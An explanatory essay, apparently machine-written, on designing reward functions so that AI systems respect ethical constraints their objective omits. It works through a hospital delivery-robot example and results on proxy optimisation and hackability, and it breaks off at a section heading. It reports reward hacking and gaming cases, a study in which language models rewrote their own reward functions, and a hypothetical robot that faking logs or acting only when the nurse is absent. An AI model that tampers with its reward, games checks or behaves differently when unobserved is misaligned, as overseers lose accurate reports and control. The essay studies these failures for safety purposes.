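# Designing Reward Functions for AI Systems That Must Respect Ethical Constraints Their Objective Does Not State

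## How a reward directs an AI system, and how a constraint gets left out

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. Designers choose a rule, called the reward function, that gives a numerical score to the result of the system's actions. Training then adjusts the system so that its later actions score higher. Engineers have used this method to train Go programs, robots and fusion reactor controllers, and since 2022 AI companies have used it on a large scale to train language models.

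Designers usually write a reward function for a particular job, such as winning a game, delivering a parcel or getting a sum right. This is the task reward. It seldom includes everything they want the system to respect while doing the job, such as other people's sleep, privacy or property. An omitted value is something people care about that has no term in the task reward. An ethical constraint is a requirement on how the task may be done. It holds whether or not the task reward includes it, which makes it different from a quantity to maximize. Training, however, responds only to the number the task reward produces.

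### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the system is in some state, meaning a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes by chance, and the reward function outputs a number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

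Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, each extra step of delay cuts a reward's weight by 10%. At γ = 1, every reward has full weight, which works as long as episodes end.

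The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls the underlying assumption the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can express everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The chapter says the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." For example, it advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns reward for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game.

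This advice works for chess but fits ethics poorly, because much of what matters in ethics is how a goal is achieved. The chapter does not follow its own advice strictly, since it also suggests that a can-collecting robot might lose reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally separates outcome from method by defining a class of reward functions that depend only on the outcome, so that two ways of reaching the same outcome always score the same.

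### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a nurses' station. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. It can take a short route through a ward of sleeping patients, take a longer route around the ward, or refuse the job. With γ = 1, the returns are as follows.

| Choice | Steps | Return | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | woken |
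| Detour | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | asleep |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | asleep |

Training selects the behavior in the first row, so the robot wakes the patients. The learning has worked correctly. The robot's cameras may detect every bed, and its state may record who is asleep, but the return is 6 whether the ward is full or empty.

Even settings that look purely technical can affect the choice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the ward route is worth about 3.9 and the considerate detour about −0.9, which is now worse than doing nothing. A designer who picked that discount factor to speed up training would have made a decision about the patients without noticing.

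In an example this small, everyone can see exactly what the reward leaves out. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a toy cleaning task for the same reason. It builds in a known gap between the true reward and the proxy, the measurable stand-in that the system optimises, and can then measure precisely how much of the gap a remedy closes. In the hospital example, the reward omits the sleep of patients on the ward, and the robot's route differs by four points of return from the one the hospital would presumably choose.

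### The same scheme in language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model of a task to a language model writing an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the only randomness is in the language model's choice of tokens. An episode is one complete response. The discount factor is commonly 1, and the reward is typically zero until the response ends and receives a single score.

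Yang and colleagues describe three possible sources of the score: a reward model that developers train on comparisons between pairs of answers, a fixed rule (such as whether a program passes its tests), or another language model acting as judge. A verifier is a program or model that checks a finished run and whose verdict serves as the reward. The simplest kind appears in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of getting the answer right.

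That leaves out a lot. Suppose a coding agent's verifier runs a set of tests. If the tests pass, the agent scores 1 whether it deletes a colleague's files to free disk space or asks first. This resembles the hospital ward example, except that here training can leave the careless route in place even if it isn't shorter.

Reward models and judges may mark down a cruel answer even if nobody wrote a rule against cruelty, but they can score only what they are shown. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount a 2017 case in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the ones where it seemed to be grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the viewers had. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference models, safety costs and verifiers alike as approximations,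 and calls the resulting trouble "a structural problem in decision systems." Recent evidence gives little reason to disagree. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved, and reports the old failures recurring in systems built on large pretrained models.

### Early statements of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, raised this worry in a 1959 lecture that *Science* printed the next year. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills its owner's warehouses with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if we cannot step in once such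 a machine is running, we need to make sure beforehand that the purpose we give it is the one we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it."

Wiener's argument in that passage depends largely on speed. If a machine is slow, someone will correct a bad instruction before it does serious harm. Wiener feared machines that finish before anyone has understood what they are doing.

Most later research starts from the version of this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but nobody can list every other object in the room that needs the same protection. *Concrete Problems* argues that an objective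 covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to every other aspect, so the system will disturb any of them for even a tiny gain on the task. The designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment."

### Omission and three other failures

This kind of indifference is easy to confuse with other ways a trained system can misbehave. A useful test is to score an accurate record of what the robot did with the reward function. In a case of omission, the reward function has no term for the patients, so it will score the ward route above the detour every time, even when the record is accurate.

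Suppose instead that the designers did think of the patients and subtracted 3 for waking them. The ward route then returns 3 and the detour still returns 2, so the robot goes through the ward as before. The behaviour is the same, but the fault is now a wrong weight, which a larger penalty would fix. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) first chooses which terms go into the reward, then fits their weights by asking people which outcomes they prefer. Fitting the weights cannot make up for a missing term. If the reward counts only deliveries and steps, the only way to make the detour win is to reward each step, and the robot would then keep walking the corridors to collect more reward.

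A system might also tamper with its reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that a reward has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors, and a system that can reach that spot could in principle give itself a high score. The hospital robot might mark parcels as delivered in the log without moving. A complete reward function would not prevent this, because the robot could write its own score whatever the function included. Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to tamper with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on a series of tasks that grew steadily easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs on new tasks, and further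 training against gaming did not eliminate it. According to the review, the training was artificial and the behaviour may not arise without it.

In the last failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns something else. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the definition by Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which a system keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions "yet pursues the wrong goal." Suppose the hospital robot trains with an adequate penalty for waking patients, in a building where the quiet corridor happens to have a blue floor. It may learn to follow blue floors. It would then wake patients in a hospital whose wards have blue floors, and the reward function would score that trip badly if it were run. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, finds the clearest cases in people. Someone who refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction is acting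 on learned values, even though their brain's reward system would register a high reward if they took it.

The term "reward hacking" is often used loosely to cover omission as well. *Reward Function Design* treats it as nearly a synonym for any reward that encourages behaviour its programmer did not want. Amodei and colleagues use it more narrowly, for cases where the system finds an easy way to score without doing the job, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its vision. The hospital robot is not reward hacking in this narrower sense, because it does deliver the medicines, and quickly. This makes omission harder to spot than hacking, because anyone who checks whether the system did its task will find that it did.

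### Why constraints go unstated

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the misspecification of rewards is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable," not just the result of careless design. They compare a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers gave up long ago on writing contracts that cover every contingency, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions fall short for much the same reasons.

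People leave some constraints unstated because they seem obvious. A contract may say only that a seller will deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but both parties also assume that the seller is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop, and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. Such omissions seldom matter much between people, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A hospital does not tell a new porter to keep quiet on the ward at three in the morning, since any porter knows to. Reinforcement learning on its own has no such background, so whatever the designer took for granted and left unstated is absent from training.

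Other constraints are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to count, quality and diversity cost money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the reward and leave out diversity and well-being, although they know they care about both. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from such an omission eventually exceeds the gain from optimisation. In the hospital, the wheels come with a step counter, but counting woken patients would take microphones or cameras by the beds, which raise an ethical problem of their own.

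Sometimes a reward works in every case the designer tried but fails in others. The hospital robot's designers, for example, may have run every trial at noon, when nobody was asleep. OpenAI once trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward and assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues recount that the boat instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats, for a score about 20 percent above that of human players. They also describe a StarCraft II experiment in which researchers rewarded a team of agents for the damage it did to enemy units. When the enemies had shields that grew back, the agents held off, let the shields recover and then hit them again.

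Nobody could have written down the remaining constraints, because nobody yet knew of them. The vases were an example. *Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, describes another delivery robot, which must not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though it may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. It concludes that a robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to specify them all for each task. New cases also appear after release, such as when a hospital turns a storeroom on its robot's route into a sleep clinic.

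Designers often know this and plan to revise the reward as problems appear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list such planned revision as one reason for incompleteness, and it can be a sensible choice when waiting would do more harm than the mistakes. But it depends on someone noticing the mistakes in time, which was Wiener's point about the bottle factory. A hospital that judges its robot by its return will see a 6 every night and will need another source of information to learn how the patients are affected.

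## What optimisation does to a value the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a system that optimises its reward hard enough uses up a value the reward omits. How worrying this result is depends on the conditions, some of which are more plausible than others.

### Four premises and a short proof

The model represents each attribute of the world that people value as a number sᵢ, and true utility U rises with every attribute. The designer gives the robot (which stands for any AI system) a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. A cost function C represents this limit: it rises whenever any attribute rises, and a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The robot moves through possible states until the proxy is as high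 as these limits permit.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value (Theorem 1).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process settled at a state s* where some omitted attribute k was still above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε would not change the proxy, which does not depend on k, but it would free some of the budget. That budget could then be used to raise an included attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s*, so s* was not the maximum.

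This argument holds even if the robot is not hostile to the omitted attribute and does not detect it. In the hospital, the shared resource is time, and training eliminates the four extra steps the robot takes on the detour to avoid waking patients.

### The recommendation example in numbers

In the recommendation system described earlier, true utility is the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5.

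Suppose the system starts from a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. This feed uses the whole budget and has a utility of 16. The designers again reward only revenue and engagement quality. On one possible path, the two rewarded attributes rise together while the other two fall together.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
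|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility first climbs from 16 to 20, then falls by almost 6 while the proxy keeps rising. The last step has the worst trade-off, with the proxy gaining about 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose a combined 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy and found an eventual loss each time. Rubric experiments, described in a later section, show the same pattern in language models.

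The example assumes that attributes cannot fall below 0, because a squared cost rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. At −3, a further drop would use up budget instead of freeing it, which would break the premise that cost always rises with each attribute. This floor also limits the damage, since the system stops at 14.1 and cannot reach a terrible outcome.

### How bad the final state can be

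Theorem 1 alone does not imply that the final state is bad. By Theorem 2, for any utility level u, however low, complete optimisation eventually takes true utility down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The condition is that, for every u, the states that are feasible with the available resources and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u, so no trade between attributes stays acceptable indefinitely. Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. Each extra unit of revenue adds less utility for the resources it uses, until the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

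Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true utility is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, each with a minimum of 0, under a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the start is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether optimisation will do harm from a given starting point. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can surely make people worse off even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

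Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that complete optimisation ends in a worse state than today's. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. It is more useful because a designer can at least try to judge whether it holds.

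This condition is still stricter than necessary. The recommendation system starting at (1, 1, 7, 7) fails it, because a state with no diversity and about 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, higher than the starting utility of 16. Yet the system still ends at a utility of 14.1. By Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes fall to their floors together, so it is enough to compare the starting state with the best state in which all of them are at their floors.

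### Values that do not compete with the task

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that lowering the omitted attribute frees something the robot can use to increase the proxy. If the hospital's quiet corridor were also four steps long, both routes would return 6, and nothing in training would push the robot towards the ward. If building work made the ward route twelve steps long, the robot would take the quiet corridor and let the patients sleep, but only because that route was faster.

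So optimising a reward that omits a value need not reduce that value. Even if the value falls to its floor, the outcome can still be the best available. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. With floors at 0, optimisation ends at (0, 5), which also maximises true utility.

This is a sound objection to treating the theorem as a general law about omitted values, but it is less reassuring in practice, for two reasons. First, when two routes are equally long, the one the robot learns may depend on chance, so a tie does not protect the omitted value. Second, whether two values compete depends on what the system can do. A robot that can only follow marked corridors cannot trade patients' privacy for speed, but a more capable one might learn that patients' records predict which lifts will be busy, and could then save steps by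 violating privacy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, claimed only that a system optimising some of the variables will "often" set the others to extreme values. That claim seems right, and it is weaker than what the theorem establishes given its premises.

### Values that correlate with the proxy

A proxy can protect a value it omits if harming that value also lowers the proxy. Suppose a night nurse stops the robot for five steps whenever it wakes someone. The ward route then takes nine steps and earns 1, while the detour still earns 2, so the robot takes the detour. This protection lasts only while the nurse is there, and a robot that learns when the nurse takes a break can cross the ward then and earn 6 again.

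Many correlations are looser than this, and optimisation tends to break them. Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it includes. The theorem therefore covers a designer who cares about x alone but rewards y because the two usually go together. If x and y compete for resources, optimising y reduces x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines when such a correlation survives optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper separates the true goal from the error in the proxy and compares their tails, or how often each takes extreme values. When the goal has the heavier tail, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect real success, and optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation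 among the top scores shrinks towards zero and further optimisation is wasted. In the worst case the correlation turns negative, and further optimisation makes the true outcome worse. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the extreme behaviour that strong optimisation selects.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, rather than a single proxy. This guards against more kinds of error, but someone still has to decide how much correlation to assume.

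### Optimisation that stops short

Theorem 1 describes the end of the process, and real training usually stops before then. In the recommendation example, a designer who stopped when each attribute reached 5 would reach the best possible state with the incomplete proxy. It is difficult to know when to stop, though, because the proxy is at 10 at that moment and still rising.

Neth considers a modest strategy of optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving overall, not a measurement of each attribute. Even that sense may be hard to get, because harm can arrive late or have other causes. Harm can also arrive suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for some time and then collapsed.

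*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives some theoretical support for stopping optimisation early, with a result called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is a proxy carrying only that much which, with the right amount of optimisation, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The result assumes that some of those uninformed policies are better than others. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and stopping point exist, but gives no way to find either.

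The same work estimates how much information a reward would need to be safe under unlimited optimisation. The lower bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list in case the first ones turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, this suggests terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A variant lets outcomes within a group share a value but keeps different groups independent. Ethical rules fit neither assumption, because a rule as short as "Do not wake the patients" excludes a vast number of outcomes, in groups that otherwise have little in common.

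A system may also optimise its reward incompletely because it still gives some weight to what the reward omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this case by adapting the work of the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the model, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The system gives a measured quality i the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where rᵢ is the quality's weight in the evaluation and wᵢ is its true weight. It gives an unmeasured quality only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

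In a simple example, a system has ten units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, only one of which is measured. Every weight r and w is 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is five units each. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets two units, and at λ = 0.9 it gets about 0.1. So the omitted value declines but does not necessarily fall to its floor, which probably describes current language models better than Theorem 1 does. The result still assumes that total effort is fixed, and therefore that values compete.

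Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and twenty create at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero. This count does not weight qualities by importance, so the harm need not grow at the same rate.

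### Updating the objective and freezing the rest

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to revise the proxy as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the budget that the increase uses. In the recommendation example this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have about 0.07, so the designers are right to reward the first two. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop optimising this proxy because going further would reduce utility.

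"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility, as long as the state stays close to the one in which the designer chose the proxy. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it gives up no more of the omitted attributes than its gains require. A wasteful robot might, for example, destroy any amount of diversity for a little revenue, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its objective.

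Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires measuring every attribute as well as true utility, and that a designer who could do this would hardly need a proxy. This is the most serious problem with the remedy. The looser advice to keep revising the proxy still stands.

The other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the robot optimises the rest. Gains in the proxy are then gains in true utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes as people do. But freezing diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units of budget, so revenue and quality stay at 1 and nothing improves. Raising true utility from 16 to 20 requires giving up some diversity or well-being. Freezing also assumes the robot can avoid affecting things nobody has listed for it, which is the problem that impact penalties try to solve.

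Combining the two remedies does better in theory, but it requires the assumptions of both. If the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

### Rewards that list everything

Even a reward that includes every attribute people value can lead to a bad outcome if it weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute and err only in how they trade one against another. They prove that for any efficient state, meaning one where no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind will lead there, however little people value that state. Their example is a restaurant agent with accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, it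 gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

In the recommendation example, the whole budget goes to one attribute in the worst efficient states, for a utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four values can therefore end lower than the 14.1 reached by omitting two of them. But if the proxy is a weighted sum that counts revenue and quality twice as heavily as the other two, the system ends at about 19, and it drops below its starting utility of 16 only when the weights are wrong by a factor of more than seven. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. On these numbers, including a value with a poor weight is usually much safer than omitting it.

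Some small errors in a reward do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that is correct except for a small bonus on something useful only as a means. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a reward of M but commits the system to a very long wait before it can receive any more. A mistaken bonus of M/20 at the intermediate step then makes staying there permanently more rewarding than going on to the goal. The hospital equivalent would be a robot that receives a small reward for every step spent at its charging point and never leaves.

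### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems need a shared budget. Skalse and colleagues drop that premise and ask a more general question about any MDP: can a change of policy raise the proxy and lower the true reward? They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

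where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. This definition covers omission as well as trickery.

Leaving something out is sometimes safe by this standard. Suppose someone wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned and values them equally. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot can only either clean or skip each room, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the omitted rooms together must be worth no more than the least valuable room the reward includes.

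Suppose that waking the ward in the hospital example is as bad as losing 5 points. The table compares the original task reward with a simpler one that gives 10 points for a delivery and ignores steps.

| Choice | Task reward | Delivery-only reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Detour | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task reward is hackable because it ranks the ward above the detour, the reverse of the true reward's ranking. The delivery-only reward is unhackable across these three choices because it never reverses the true ranking. However, it scores the ward and the detour equally, so it doesn't favour the option that protects the patients' sleep.

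That safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. A robot that always takes the ward scores 10 on deliveries and 1 on the true reward. One that takes the detour on nine nights out of ten and refuses on the tenth averages 9 and 1.8, so the higher delivery score now goes with the lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return of one while lowering that of the other. They prove that if a system can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected return is a sum over states and actions of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state (with later visits discounted), so it is a linear function of those frequencies. If neither reward gives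 every policy the same score, the two linear functions either increase in the same direction, and so rank all policies identically, or some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem.

With a finite list of policies, a safe and useful proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, which fails when the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. In the simplest case, with two policies, any reward that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. The paper also extends the impossibility result to systems that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. A hospital robot with a perfect reward would still wake patients if its simulator treated the ward doors as soundproof.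 For such errors, a safe approximation may not exist even with a finite list of policies.

These results are easy to overstate, because hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," as Skalse and colleagues write. A reward counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach them or the reversal is harmless. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change that its reward undervalues. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

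*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a hospital would want to know. If porters currently take the detour, for a true reward of 2, a robot that goes through the ward makes things worse. If nobody currently delivers medicines at night, the same robot is an improvement, although it wakes the patients.

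Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task cannot be relied on to respect people's broader values. They suggest limiting how hard the system optimises or which policies it can choose. Limiting the policies works in the hospital example. Removing the ward from the robot's map leaves only the detour and refusal, and the task reward ranks these correctly, even when the robot mixes them at random. But someone has to know that the ward should be removed and keep the map up to date.

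## What an ethical constraint is and who supplies it

The decision to keep the robot out of the ward has several parts. Waking a patient might be forbidden, or it might only be bad and worth a reasonable effort to avoid. The rule might cover only what the robot does, or also what it could stop others from doing. It might not apply in an emergency. Someone also needs the authority to set the rule. A designer who goes straight to a formula settles all of this anyway, usually without noticing.

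### Forbidden, or merely bad

Philosophers distinguish deontic words from evaluative ones. People use deontic words, such as "right", "forbidden" and "required", to judge whether an action is allowed, and evaluative words, such as "good", "bad" and "better", to judge how good or bad it is. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) applies this distinction to reinforcement learning. Goodness comes in degrees and rightness does not, so the ward route can be slightly worse than the detour but not slightly forbidden. Goodness also has a neutral point, which rightness lacks.

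A reward also comes in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik argue that it cannot be a deontic verdict. At most it measures how good an action is, or how strong a reason there is to take it. Verdicts depend on the policy, because an action is right relative to a given reward function if the best policy includes it. By that standard, the ward route is right under the hospital's task reward, but only in the sense that a chess move is right for a player who wants to win. To judge whether an action is morally right or wrong, they argue, the designer needs a separate reward function that represents morality.

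In the hospital, this could be a function that gives −1 for waking patients and 0 otherwise. The detour and refusal then tie as morally best, and the detour ranks first because it earns more task reward. This ordering is called lexical priority, in which a lower-ranked aim counts only among options that are equally good on the higher-ranked one.

Knoks and Slavkovik write that researchers' criteria for calling a trained system's behaviour moral "are not always clear." Their sharpest criticism is of Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), who taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues inferred a reward from demonstrations of the desired play. This reward gave eating a ghost a weight of about −0.97, whereas the game awards 200 points for it. They trained one policy on the inferred reward and another on the game's score, and used a third component to switch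 between the two. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred reward mixes the game's own aims with the intended moral penalty, which leaves no principled basis for calling any of the resulting behaviour moral.

They prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who keep a separate reward for each value and rank the values strictly. Its weakness is that the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare.

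Requiring a separate moral reward is a useful but weak test. "Cake or Death", a toy problem from Abel and colleagues (2016), passes it. The agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake, for a reward of 1, or to kill three of them, for a reward of 3. It learns to ask which act is ethical and then do it. Knoks and Slavkovik count the explicit "true ethical utility function" as a strength but call the moral theory behind it very odd. A separate function makes a designer's moral assumptions easier to find and criticise, but the assumptions can still be terrible.

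### One violation that prevents five

If the hospital forbids waking patients, the rule can still be read in two ways, which the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do, whatever its goals. A side constraint against killing, for example, forbids the agent to kill. Under a goal of minimising violations, the agent must instead bring about as few killings as possible, whoever commits them. Nozick called a theory built on such a goal a "utilitarianism of rights" (recounted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*).

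The two readings usually lead to the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case by Christopher Howard in which they differ. The mafia credibly threatens to kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Killing the sixth would minimise violations, but the side constraint forbids it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains why Nozick thinks someone who cares about killing should still refuse to kill one person to prevent more killings, a position that can seem paradoxical. His answer rests on the separateness of persons. Someone may reasonably accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When one person suffers for five others, there is no larger being who benefits overall. The entry finds this argument insufficient, since a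 utilitarian can hold that it is rational to minimise harm, whoever bears it, without supposing that such a being exists. Nozick also left open whether constraints still apply when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror."

A third option is for the robot to minimise only the violations it commits itself. Suppose a porter's rattling trolley is about to wake five sleeping patients, and the robot can stop him only by sounding its horn, which will wake one patient nearby. On another night, a loose panel on the robot will soon crash to the floor and wake five people unless the robot bangs it back into place now, which will wake one.

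| Instruction | Sound the horn? | Bang the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise all wakings | Yes | Yes |
| Minimise wakings the robot causes | No | Yes |
| Never do anything that wakes a patient | No | No |

The middle row is easy to mistake for a side constraint, especially in reinforcement learning, because the return sums rewards over the whole episode. A penalty on the robot's own violations lets it commit one violation now to avoid five later.

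For sleep, most hospitals would surely want the top row, since it would seem absurd for a robot to let five people wake just to avoid waking anyone itself. For physically restraining a confused patient or reading private records, they might well want the bottom row. A designer therefore has to choose a row for each value, because a general instruction to "respect ethical constraints" does not specify which one applies.

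### Rewriting constraints as things to maximise

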